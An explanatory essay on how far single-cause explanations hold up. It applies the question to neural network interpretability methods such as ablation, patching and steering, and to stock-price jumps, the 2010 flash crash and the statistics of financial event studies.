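# Single-cause explanations of distributed causes in neural network interpretability

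## What does it mean to say that one part of a network caused a behaviour?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internals. Many of its findings are *single-cause explanations*, which credit a behaviour to one part of the network, or to one small group of connected parts, and leave out the rest. A *part* can be any unit that a researcher can test separately, from a single neuron to a whole layer. A single-cause explanation is misleading when the behaviour has a *distributed cause*, meaning that many parts contribute and none accounts for most of the effect alone.

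Explanations have to simplify, because a complete causal account of any complicated system would be too cumbersome to use, as Saphra and Wiegreffe argue in *Mechanistic?* (2024). Simplifying becomes a problem when the omitted parts contributed much of the behaviour. The standard experiments can correctly show that a part matters without showing how much of the behaviour it accounts for. The central question about single-cause explanations is how much of the behaviour they usually leave out, and how a researcher could measure it.

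### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture, and much later interpretability work builds on its description. A transformer receives text as a row of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each one. It looks up a starting vector for each token and sends these vectors through a stack of layers, each with an attention stage followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). After the last layer, it turns the final token's vector into a score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next.

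Attention moves information from one token to another. An attention stage contains several *heads* that work in parallel, and each head reads information from the vectors of earlier tokens and writes it into the vector of the current one. In "The keys to the cabinet", attention has to carry the fact that "keys" is plural forward to "cabinet", because the model picks the verb from the vector at "cabinet". The MLP handles each token separately. Each of its thousands of neurons computes one number from the token's vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that number.

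Heads and MLPs change the vector only by adding to it. At any point, the vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, which Elhage and colleagues call the *residual stream*. A later layer receives only this total, which isn't enough to determine how much each part contributed. Earlier outputs can also bypass any given head or MLP, because they stay in the sum and reach later layers whether or not that part uses them, unless some part cancels them by adding their negative.

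Even a small model has many parts that could cause a behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies grammar in Pythia-1b, an open model with 16 layers. Each layer has 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, giving the model 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons in total.

### Features, directions and circuits

Neurons are easy to test but often hard to interpret, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give in *Circuit Tracing*, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore look for *features*, properties of the input or of the model's own state that the network represents. A feature often takes the form of a *direction*, a vector in the space of a layer's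 activations (the numbers the layer computes on a given input) that researchers take to represent a concept. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a direction for grammatical number in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. The output of a single attention head falls on one side of this axis for plural subjects and on the other for singular subjects.

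Researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* to find features without naming them in advance. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions often match concepts that a person can recognise, though nothing guarantees it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a subspace of the model's representations, and treats its meaning as a separate question that needs evidence.

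What counts as "one part" depends on the unit chosen. Features from sparse autoencoders typically combine a very large number of neurons, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda note in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), so a single-feature explanation may involve a great many neurons. Researchers can also use neurons as the unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that plain MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as these features.

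A *circuit* is a connected set of parts, formally a subgraph of the network, that researchers hold responsible for a task. An *attribution graph* is a similar map for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one by replacing the model's MLPs with a more readable substitute made of features and drawing an edge wherever one feature contributes directly to another. They add a correction so that the substitute's outputs on that prompt match the original's exactly. The substitute could still produce those outputs by a different mechanism, so they also perturb features in the original model and check that the results agree with the graph, which they mostly do. The full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning with the default settings cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%, so the graph that people read omits some of the cause.

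### Ablation, patching and steering

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the basic experiment with a two-word prompt. A model should prefer "is" after "The manager" and "are" after "The managers". The logit of "is" minus the logit of "are" measures this behaviour, and should be positive for the first prompt and negative for the second. A researcher might suspect that one head carries the subject's grammatical number.

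In an *ablation*, the researcher runs the model on "The manager" but replaces the head's output with a fixed value, usually zero or the head's average over many texts, and measures how far the score falls. Ablation is crude, partly because zero has no special meaning for most parts, and even an average can be a value that the part never takes in normal use. The head may also carry several kinds of information, and ablation removes all of them, so a fall in the score could mean that the head carried grammatical number or something more general that the model needs for any sentence.

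*Patching* narrows this down by borrowing a value from the other prompt:

1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on "The manager" and record the score.
3. Run it on "The manager" again, overwrite the head's output with the saved one, and let all later parts recompute.
4. Compare the new score with the one from step 2.

If the score moves towards "are", the head carried something that depends on number, because only number differs between the two prompts. But patching cannot find parts that treat both prompts alike. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of asking a model which country Angela Merkel or Joe Biden leads. Patching between these prompts finds parts that distinguish the two people but misses any part that only registers that the answer should be a country. In the manager example, patching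 would miss parts that register that a verb comes next, although the model could not produce "is" without them.

*Steering* adds a direction to the activations to change the behaviour. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the number direction they had found using English sentences, scaled it by a strength chosen on separate examples, and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences. This turned singular verbs plural, and subtracting the direction did the reverse. The model's other top predictions mostly stayed the same. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, extracted a single axis for number from each of six language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and found that flipping the axis inverted grammatical number throughout the text the models then wrote.

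These experiments are impressive demonstrations of control, but they are weaker evidence of how many parts are involved, because any number of heads and neurons can write to the same direction in the running sum. A behaviour can depend on one direction at one layer and still have a distributed cause in the components that write to it. When the researcher picks the strength, the result shows only how the model responds to a push of that size, and the unsteered model may have relied on the direction much less.

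### Two formulas for an effect

Patching can run in either direction, and each direction has its own formula. Write *a* for "The manager", *a′* for "The managers", *M* for the part or set of parts under test, and *Y* for the score. *M*(*a′*) is the value that *M* takes on "The managers", and *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)) is the score when the model runs on "The manager" with that value patched in. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, give the two *indirect effects* as:

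Loss when only *M* takes its alternative values: *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*))

Gain when only *M* is restored: *Y*(*a′*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a′*, *M*(*a′*))

The loss measures *necessity*, how far the behaviour depends on *M* while everything else starts out intact. The gain measures *sufficiency*, how much of the behaviour *M* restores when everything else starts from the wrong prompt. If *M* is a set, the whole set gets one number, which does not show which members are responsible for the effect.

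For example, Yao and colleagues gave Pythia-1b prompts like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and scored it by the logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. The intact model's average score is 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of the right verb. Switching the subject between singular and plural lowers the score to −3.48, a swing of 6.96. Patching only head 7 of layer 13 lowers it to −1.25, a drop of 4.73, so that head accounts for 68% of the swing.

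Yao and colleagues call this 68% the head's "sufficiency", although the calculation follows the loss formula. Both readings are fair, because putting the plural value into the singular run removes support for "is" and adds support for "are". The same run therefore tests whether the head was needed for "is" and whether it is enough to produce "are". Their "necessity" figure comes from setting the head to its average, which lowers the score from 3.48 to 1.15, or by 67%.

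A high sufficiency figure needs careful interpretation. A head in layer 13 computes its output from what the previous layers wrote, so restoring that output also restores the results of their computations, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. In the extreme case, restoring the entire residual stream at the final token after the last layer would recover 100% of the behaviour without explaining any of it.

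The loss and the gain can differ. The loss minus the gain is an *interaction* term, *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)) − *Y*(*a′*, *M*(*a*)) + *Y*(*a′*). It is zero if the contributions of *M* and the rest add up, and it grows as the effect of *M* depends more on what the rest is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked attention heads by each formula. For subject-verb agreement the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. For a task in which the model must work out which of two people received something, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in one model. They attributed the close match on agreement to prompts that differ by a single word, which makes the choice of formula matter less than usual.

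### An effect, the main cause, the only cause

Saying that part of a network "causes" or "controls" a behaviour can mean that the part affects the behaviour, is its main cause, or is its only cause. These claims need different evidence, but people often fail to distinguish them.

If intervening on part of a network changes a behaviour, this shows that the part affects it. Joshi and colleagues caution against concluding more, using the example of refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests. If changing the activations at some layer changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, but it does not follow that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism. Correlation is weaker evidence, because a classifier that predicts refusal from the activations shows only that the information is present, and the model might not use it.

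Calling a part the main cause requires comparing its effect with the total effect. In Pythia-1b, head 7 of layer 13 accounts for a loss of 4.73, out of the 6.96 that the full change of prompt produces. That is about 68%, so by this measure, and on those prompts, the head is the main cause of agreement. A head that accounted for 5% of the total would also have an effect, and with enough prompts the evidence for that effect could be just as strong.

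The head is not the only cause. With its output set to the average, the model still favours the right verb by about 3 to 1. Yao and colleagues found a weaker second channel through a head in layer 15, and some neurons at the preposition that also carry the signal. Combining the main head with 18 neurons raised the share of the swing from 68% to 83%, and they say they do not regard this circuit as the complete mechanism. Inside the head, though, one direction out of 256 reproduces essentially the whole of the head's effect, and intervening on the other 255 has little effect. The claim that a single direction is the only cause is therefore close to true of the head's contribution, but not of the model's behaviour.

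The contributions of separate parts also don't have to add up to 100%. In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a second attention head that helps the main one and a third that pushes the model towards the wrong verb.

These claims are confused partly because of how researchers present circuits. Mueller observes that they start with effects of every size, choose a more or less arbitrary cut-off, and keep the parts that pass it. In the resulting diagram, a head that barely passed looks much like one that accounts for most of the effect, and the parts that were left out appear to have no effect.

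A small effect also doesn't show that a part plays no role. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reports that ablating any particular circuit did little damage to subject-verb agreement, and suggests that several circuits might be computing the subject's number redundantly. Testing one part at a time can miss a cause when two parts act at once and either would be enough alone (*overdetermination*), or when a *backup* takes over after the main part fails.

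The same problem has a longer history in finance. When a share price jumps, commentators usually credit news from that day. The news may well have moved the price, but it may not account for most of the jump, and a jump of that size may not have needed any news at all. Economists have checked large price moves against the day's news and developed *event studies*, which subtract the part of a price change predicted by the movement of the whole market and credit an event only with the remainder, the *abnormal return*. Interpretability researchers have a large advantage because they can run a model on the same prompt as often as they like, changing a different part each time, while economists cannot rerun a trading day without the announcement.

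## Do large stock-price moves have identifiable causes?

Some large stock-price moves clearly have identifiable causes. US shares fell 6.62% on the Monday after President Eisenhower's heart attack in September 1955, and it is hard to think of another explanation. Whether news accounts for most price movement is disputed. It should if share prices change only when investors learn something about future profits or the rate at which to discount those profits.

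### Economic news and the fifty largest moves

Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, tested this claim on the US market as a whole. They used seven monthly series for 1926 to 1985, including dividends, industrial production, interest rates and inflation. They forecast each series from earlier values of all seven and treated the forecast errors as that month's news. In a regression, these errors explained about 19% of the variance in stock returns. A looser version that also used the values of the series over the following two months explained between 29% and 39%. That version can overstate how much news explains, because a rising market may itself stimulate the economy in the months that follow. They concluded that economic news could hardly explain more than a third of the variance.

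Wars and elections don't show up directly in monthly statistics, so "What Moves Stock Prices?" also examined 49 major events between 1941 and 1987. It included only events that led the *New York Times* and that the paper's business pages linked to the market, which favours large reactions. The market moved an average of 1.46% in either direction on these days, against 0.56% for all days in the period. Some dramatic events coincided with only small moves, such as the 0.27% fall on the day a gunman shot President Reagan. The variance of returns on event days was 6.4 times that on ordinary days. Events on this scale would therefore have to occur about every sixth trading day to account for all of the market's movement, and they are much rarer than that.

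Cutler and colleagues then worked in the other direction, listing the 50 largest daily moves since 1946 beside the explanations in the *New York Times*. A few entries give the flavour:

| Date | Move | Explanation in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 1987 | −20.47% | Worry about the falling dollar and the trade deficit |
| 3 September 1946 | −6.73% | "no basic reason for the assault on prices" |
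| 28 May 1962 | −6.68% | President Kennedy forces steel companies to reverse a price rise |
| 26 September 1955 | −6.62% | Eisenhower's heart attack |
| 29 June 1962 | +3.44% | Prices had fallen so far that a rally was due |

They judged that on most of the 50 days the reported cause was not particularly important, and they found nothing more convincing in reports from neighbouring days. This part of the study rests on their judgement, since nobody knows how far worry about a trade deficit should move share prices. But the explanation reported for 19 October 1987 hardly seems enough to account for the loss of a fifth of the market's value. In *Events That Shook the Market*, Fair (2002) searched newswires for events behind large five-minute moves in stock-index futures and found none for many of those moves.

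Price moves in individual companies' shares are no easier to explain. In *R²*, Roll (1988) used economy-wide influences and the returns of other firms in the same industry to explain the returns of large stocks. On average, these factors explained about 35% of the variance in monthly returns and 20% in daily returns. If public news about each company drove the rest, excluding the days with news should have improved the fit a great deal, but it hardly did. According to *What Moves Stock Prices* (Cornell, 2013), Roll's work prompted the study by Cutler and colleagues.

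Roll thought that the unexplained part reflected "either private information or else occasional frenzy unrelated to concrete information". *Does Greater Firm-Specific Return Variation Mean More or Less Informed Stock Pricing?* (Durnev, Morck and colleagues, 2003) found some support for private information. Current returns were more closely associated with future earnings in firms and industries with a low R². So at least some of the unexplained movement seems to have reflected information that had not yet reached the press.

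### Jumps within the trading day

Daily data can hide the connection between news and trades, because a single day contains many of both. In *Stock price jumps*, Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues (2008) matched price changes to the news minute by minute. They counted a jump whenever a stock's price change within one minute was more than four times the average over the preceding 120 minutes. In about 165 US stocks over 149 trading days, they found 177,674 jumps and only 6,443 news items about the companies. Even if each item had caused a jump, more than 96% of the jumps would not have been caused by company news. Most items caused no jump, and the chance of a jump only doubled in the two minutes after an item appeared.

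Many of these jumps, however, are far smaller than the crash of 1987. A typical stock had seven or eight a day. Larger jumps are more likely to be linked to news. The number of jumps above a threshold *s* falls roughly as *s*⁻⁴, while the number linked to news falls only as *s*⁻²·⁷. The share linked to news therefore grows as *s*¹·³, or about two and a half times for each doubling of the threshold. Most jumps at the thresholds studied are still unexplained, but this trend is a reason not to apply the 96% figure to very large moves.

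News about the whole economy could explain some of the remaining jumps. Joulin and colleagues assumed that such news had arrived in any minute when roughly a tenth of the stocks jumped together. These minutes accounted for 13% of the individual jumps, or 21% once they included moves shared by a single industry. They also ruled out unusually large trades as the main cause.

They conjecture that these jumps happen because few orders are waiting on the exchange. At any moment, the waiting orders amount to between a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a company's market value, and traders quickly withdraw them when they sense trouble. An ordinary run of sell orders can then use up the remaining buy orders and send the price down sharply. If this is right, the cause of such jumps is distributed across many small orders and cancellations.

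Volatility (the typical size of price changes) rises at a jump and then settles, and the way it settles supports the idea that there are two kinds of jump. Joulin and colleagues found that the excess volatility faded roughly in proportion to 1/*t* after jumps with news and to 1/√*t* after jumps without news, where *t* is the time since the jump. At those rates, the excess after 25 minutes would be a twenty-fifth of its one-minute level if there was news and a fifth if there wasn't.

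Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, extended this into a way of sorting jumps by how they build up and fade. They used five years of data on 300 stocks, grouped jumps that came in quick succession, and removed groups that coincided with jumps in more than 30 stocks. Of the remaining 106,680 groups, 1,073 began around the time of a news item. Those groups tended to arrive abruptly and fade quickly. The others followed a slow build-up in volatility, detectable up to 75 minutes beforehand, and faded more slowly.

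A build-up of this kind is what one would expect if price moves provoke further price moves. The standard model is a self-exciting process:

λ(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) + Σ φ(*t* − *t*ᵢ), summed over all earlier moves *t*ᵢ

Here λ(*t*) is the rate of price moves at time *t*, λ₀(*t*) is the rate due to outside influences, and φ is the extra rate that each earlier move still contributes. The area under φ, written *n*, is the average number of further moves that one move directly sets off. If *n* is 0.9, each outside influence that moves the price leads to ten moves on average (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). Marcaccioli and colleagues found shapes consistent with an *n* close to 1, though they acknowledge that other researchers dispute such a high value. In such a market, the first move in a cascade can be trivial, and finding it would explain very little about the cascade's size.

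A single jump's shape is only weak evidence of whether it was linked to news. A classifier that Marcaccioli and colleagues trained on shape scored a random news jump above a random no-news jump about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The mismatch between shape and news was larger in *Riding Wavelets* (Aubrun, Morel and colleagues, 2024), which measured the shapes of 37,452 jumps with a different technique and kept many of the jumps that several stocks shared. Only 4.3% of the jumps came within three minutes of a news item, but about half had the lopsided profile, quiet before and busy after, that should indicate an outside shock.

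Missed news explains some of this. On 24 September 2019, 248 stocks jumped in the same minute when Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump, but labels based on company news did not capture the event. Contagion may explain more. If one stock jumps for internal reasons and traders in other stocks react to it, the later jumps look external although there was no news. Conversely, traders become active before a scheduled announcement, which makes an external jump look internal. The evidence for two kinds of jump is fairly good on average, but nobody can yet say with confidence what share of jumps is of each kind.

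### Better ways of recognising news

All of these studies depend on identifying the relevant news, and Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues argue in *Which News Moves Stock Prices?* (2012) that researchers had been bad at it. They analysed 1.9 million Dow Jones stories about S&P 500 companies, published between 2000 and 2009. Their software searched each story for a definite event, such as an acquisition, a lawsuit or a change in an analyst's rating, and found such an event in only half of them. Stock prices were about as volatile on days with only irrelevant stories as on days with no stories, and more than twice as volatile on days with relevant news.

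They then repeated Roll's test with the better labels. The movement of the whole market explained 33% of the variance in a stock's returns on days without news and 16% on days with relevant news. Roll had looked for this gap and failed to find it. Extreme moves also tended to reverse afterwards if there had been no relevant news, and to continue slightly if there had. So some of the moves without news were probably overreactions or caused by temporary shortages of buyers or sellers.

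A later study by the same group, *Information, trading, and volatility*, helps reconcile these results with those of Joulin and colleagues. Relevant news accounted for 49.6% of company-specific volatility overnight but only 12.4% during trading hours. Joulin and colleagues looked only at trading hours, and they point out that companies tend to publish big surprises overnight. Both groups can be right, since a study of trading hours alone leaves out the period when news accounts for a larger share of volatility.

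*What Moves Stock Prices?* (Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses a statistical model to divide the variance of stock returns by source. It attributes 37% to public information about the company, 24% to private information that emerges through trading, 8% to market-wide information and 31% to noise. By this estimate, information accounts for about two-thirds of the variance, but a news search would miss the private part. The split depends on the model's assumptions, since no one observes private information directly.

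Researchers have the best chance of identifying the cause of a price move after an earnings announcement, because they know exactly when the news came out and what it was. Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, gave language models the transcripts of companies' earnings calls and asked them to predict how the share price would react. The models made their predictions in real time, so their training data could not have included the outcomes. The test covered nearly 2,000 announcements from late 2025, according to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*.

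Standard methods explain up to about 8% of the variance in these reactions. Koijen and Levy explained 11% to 16% using the models' predictions. They then had the models write a rulebook based on their own mistakes, which raised the figure to about 17%, and to 19% for the best model. Another of their methods for learning from errors produced the advice that record profits alone often don't move the price, because investors already expect good results.

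Even here, more than 80% of the variance remains unexplained. The announcements could still have caused more than a fifth of the movement, because a model can include the right news and still incorrectly estimate what investors had expected or how much they would care. Koijen and Levy think the achievable R² is far higher than anyone has reached. If so, much of the unexplained variance reflects ignorance about how news affects prices.

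### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. News about the value of companies could hardly explain both the fall and the recovery. Investigators had detailed trading records, which most studies of price jumps lack, but over the following years they still proposed three different causes.

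The best-known account attributes the crash to one large sell order. In Aubrun and colleagues' summary, an algorithm that sold too fast crashed an S&P 500 futures contract in under 30 minutes, and the fall spread to other US stocks. The explanation comes from a September 2010 joint report by the two US market regulators. In the report, an investor set out to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, using a program that targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

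So the official account already involved more than a large order. The regulators also noted that the same investor had sold as many contracts before, using a different method that took more than five hours. The order's speed mattered more than its size, and that speed depended on how everyone else was trading.

In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his home in London, with *spoofing*: creating a false impression of selling pressure by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. They alleged that his orders had contributed to the crash, and many headlines called him its cause. He pleaded guilty the following year to spoofing and wire fraud, but the plea doesn't establish how far prices would have fallen without him. He had also used the same technique on many days when no crash followed.

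Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, focused on the structure of the market. Using records that identified individual trading accounts, they found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. These traders normally hold few contracts, and only briefly, so they could not have absorbed an order of that size. In the researchers' explanation, the market could not cope with unusually heavy selling.

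The three accounts are compatible. The large order could have been the trigger, while spoofing and the limited capacity of intermediaries left the market less able to withstand it. No one can rerun the afternoon to check, but suppose the crash needed both the order and a fragile market. Removing either would have prevented it, so each would get 100% of the credit when tested alone, for a total of 200%. The question of which was the real cause would then have no good answer.

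### Missing news and press explanations

A price move can have a cause even if researchers find no news to explain it. The news may be private, missing from the feed they used, or older than they assumed. *The Inefficient Pricing of News* cites studies in which prices took up to a few days to respond, and a search that covers only a few minutes would miss such cases. Feedback among traders is also a cause, though it produces no headline. Joulin and colleagues found that jumps far outnumber the items in a particular news feed, but this does not show that prices jump for no reason.

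Press explanations can lead to the opposite mistake, of assuming that a cause named in a newspaper was big enough to explain the move. For *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (2021), Baker, Bloom and colleagues had trained readers go through next-day newspaper reports on more than 8,000 large daily moves in 19 countries. In the United States they covered all 1,179 days between 1900 and 2023 on which the market moved by at least 2.5%. Newspapers gave no identifiable reason for 17% of these moves, and over the past 90 years that share has fallen from about 35% to 10%. This seems far more favourable to news than what Cutler and colleagues found, but Baker and colleagues recorded only whether a journalist named a cause, while Cutler and colleagues asked whether the named cause was big enough. Baker and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the size of the moves has come to reflect the news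 better.

They also scored how clear the cause was, combining the journalist's confidence, how easily readers could classify the report, how often those readers agreed, and whether the report gave a reason. The score seems to capture something real, since on high-clarity days more of the move tended to fall within a single 15-minute interval, as expected if one announcement set it off. Newspapers also credited moves to monetary policy more often on the day of a Federal Reserve meeting or the day after.

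At the other extreme is 26 December 2018, when US shares rose by about 5% and newspapers disagreed about why. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that investors could not explain the rise, the *New York Times* pointed to strong holiday shopping, and the *Los Angeles Times* offered three explanations of its own.

Even an explanation that looks solid may not fit the dates. Cutler and colleagues counted the fall of 28 May 1962 among their clear cases because the newspaper tied it to Kennedy's victory over the steel companies, but the companies had backed down six weeks earlier, in mid-April. Journalists also explain days without a large move. In a small random sample of such days, Baker and colleagues found that 57% of the newspaper reports gave a reason for what the market had done.

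## What must an event study show before it credits an effect to a cause?

In an event study, the researcher chooses the event first and then measures the abnormal return, whereas journalists start from a price move and look for a reason. To credit the event with an effect, the researcher must show that the abnormal return is too large to be ordinary variation and has no other good explanation.

MacKinlay (1997) suggests in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* that James Dolley's 1933 event study was the first to be published. Dolley looked at 95 stock splits, in which a company replaces each share with several cheaper ones, and found that the price rose in 57 cases and fell in 26. These counts are hard to interpret because prices may have risen for other reasons.

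Fama, Fisher, Jensen and Roll also studied splits in 1969, with a method researchers still use in much the same form. According to the textbook chapter *FFJR*, they wanted to know how fast prices adjust to a specific kind of new information. They removed the effects of market-wide movements and of dividend increases that coincided with the splits. Shares had typically done unusually well in the months before a split but did not drift upwards afterwards. Someone looking at a simple before-and-after chart could easily have credited the split with gains that came before it and probably prompted it.

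### The calculation

The procedure that MacKinlay describes has six steps:

1. Define the event and find its date without looking at the price.
2. Choose an *event window*, often the day of the announcement and the next day, because some companies announce after the exchange has closed.
3. Choose an earlier *estimation window*, such as the previous 120 trading days, and fit a straight line relating the stock's daily return to the market's.
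4. Use that line to predict the stock's return on each day of the event window, and subtract the prediction from the actual return.
5. Add up these differences over the event window.
6. Compare the total with the stock's ordinary variation.

In symbols, if *R* is the stock's return on a given day and *R*ₘ is the market's:

Abnormal return: *AR* = *R* − (α + β*R*ₘ)

Cumulative abnormal return: *CAR* = the sum of *AR* over the *L* days of the event window

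Test statistic: *z* = *CAR* / (σ√*L*)

Here β is the stock's sensitivity to the market, α is its average return on days when the market is flat, and σ is the standard deviation of the differences between actual and predicted returns in the estimation window. The two windows should not overlap, because the event's own effect would then influence the estimate of normal returns.

Suppose a company announces that its chief executive is leaving, and its shares fall 6% on a day when the market falls 3%. If α is 0 and β is 1.2, the predicted return is −3.6% and the abnormal return is −2.4%. More than half of the fall would probably have happened anyway. If σ is 2%, the abnormal return is only 1.2 standard deviations from zero. Under a normal distribution, abnormal returns at least this large in either direction occur on about 23% of ordinary days, so this one is not enough evidence to credit the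 departure with any of the fall.

The result also does not rule out an effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −6.3% to +1.5%, so the departure could have had no effect or caused a 6% fall by itself.

Now suppose 50 companies lost their chief executives on unrelated dates, and their average abnormal return was also −2.4%. If their ordinary variation is independent, most of it cancels out in the average, which has a standard deviation of 2%/√50, or 0.28%. The result is then about 8.5 standard deviations from zero, which would be strong evidence that such departures lower share prices on average. We still couldn't tell which companies lost value because of the departure, and some may have gained.

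MacKinlay calculated the *power* of such tests, which is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. These figures are for σ = 2%, a one-day window and the usual 5% significance level:

| Number of firms | Chance of detecting a 1% effect | Chance of detecting a 2% effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 17% |
| 5 | 20% | 61% |
| 10 | 35% | 89% |
| 20 | 61% | 99% |
| 50 | 94% | almost 100% |

He concludes that a test with a single event is unlikely to be useful.

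### Fixing the date and keeping the window short

The test is valid only if the researcher did not choose the date because of the price move. In a year of 250 trading days, about a dozen ordinary days will appear significant at the 5% level by chance. Someone who picks those days and then looks for news will usually find some, and the test will seem to confirm each story.

Researchers can also fix the expected direction of the effect in advance. MacKinlay did this with 600 earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. He sorted the announcements into good news, bad news and no news by comparing earnings with analysts' forecasts, without using the price reaction. On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was +0.97% for good news and −0.68% for bad news, both more than six standard errors from zero. For no news it was −0.09%, less than one standard error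 from zero. If a flaw in the method had made every announcement day look unusual, it should have shown up in the no-news group too.

A short window limits random variation and leaves less time for other news to affect returns. With 50 firms and a true effect of 1%, MacKinlay found a 94% chance of detecting the effect with daily returns, 35% with weekly returns and 12% with monthly returns.

But a short window can miss part of the effect if information leaks out early. In the earnings example, companies with good news had already gained an abnormal 1.00% over the 20 trading days before the announcement, slightly more than on the day itself. A one-day study would measure only the reaction to what investors still didn't know, not the full value of the news.

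### Other news, placebo dates and clustered events

Even in a short window, other news can arrive with the event. Economists call this a *confounding event*, and researchers often drop cases in which they find one. In a large sample, unrelated news tends to average out, but news that regularly accompanies the event does not. Dividend increases often accompany stock splits, so adding more splits to the sample would not have separated the two effects.

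A method can also find an effect when nothing has happened. Brown and Warner (1985), in *Using Daily Stock Returns*, checked for this with what are now called placebo dates. They drew 250 samples of 50 stocks and gave each stock a random date between 1962 and 1979. Because the dates were random, a test at the 5% level should find an effect in about 5% of the samples. The three methods they compared found effects in 4.4% to 6.4% of the samples.

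They then added 1% to each stock's return on its random date and ran the tests again. The methods detected this artificial effect in 76% to 80% of the samples. Even the simplest method, which subtracts the stock's own average return and ignores the market, did almost as well as the others.

Brown and Warner found that individual stocks have many more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts. Averages over 50 stocks were close to normal, but averages over five were not. For a single firm, it is therefore safer to count how often its stock has missed its predicted return by as much in the past than to rely on the normal distribution.

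Averaging also helps much less when the events are not independent. If the 50 companies in the earlier example had all announced on the same day, whatever else moved their shares that day might have affected many of them together. If the typical correlation between their abnormal returns were 0.3, the standard deviation of the average would be 1.12% instead of 0.28%, and the result would fall from 8.5 standard deviations to 2.1. One solution MacKinlay gives is to combine the firms into a portfolio and treat it as a single stock. The portfolio's past variation already includes the tendency of its members to move together.

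### When the model of normal returns is wrong

An abnormal return equals the event's effect only if the model correctly predicts what would have happened without the event. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) argues that the standard models almost certainly don't, because economists still disagree about which influences drive returns. The market as a whole is one influence, and company size is another, since the stocks of small companies tend to rise and fall together. If a model omits such an influence, its error on a given day is roughly the stock's sensitivity to the influence multiplied by the influence's size that day.

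Over many unrelated dates, the omitted influence is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so most of the error cancels. This is why Brown and Warner's simplest method worked so well on their randomly chosen dates. Adding more firms on the same date does not cancel the error, because the influence has the same value for all of them.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu demonstrated the problem with simulated stocks that responded to two influences, the market and the gap between small and large companies. They gave some stocks a true event effect of 3%, then estimated that effect with a model that included only the market. When the event date was random, the average error was less than 0.1 percentage points. When the event tended to fall on good days for small companies, the model overstated the effect by 2.7 points, nearly doubling it.

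The main real example is from the financial crisis. On 21 November 2008, news leaked that Timothy Geithner would be the next US Treasury secretary. Acemoglu and colleagues later reported that financial firms with connections to him gained from the news. The market rose more than 6% that day and again the next trading day, then fell 8.4% a week later. The connected firms had an average β of 1.43, compared with 0.83 for other financial firms. When the market rises 6.5%, this difference alone should put the connected firms ahead by 3.9 percentage points.

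In a simple comparison, firms that appeared in Geithner's appointment schedule gained 2.6% relative to other financial firms. Adjusting for β reduced this to 1.6%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu then used a *synthetic control*, a mix of unaffected stocks weighted so that its past returns closely match those of the affected stocks. When the mix could include any listed US company, the estimate fell to 0.4%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

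However, the same method gave a significant estimate of 1.6% when the comparison pool included only financial firms. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu prefer the larger pool, which matched the connected firms' sensitivities somewhat better. But the government also announced a rescue of Citigroup that weekend, and if this moved bank shares generally, other banks might be the fairer comparison. The original finding looks doubtful, but the new analysis isn't conclusive.

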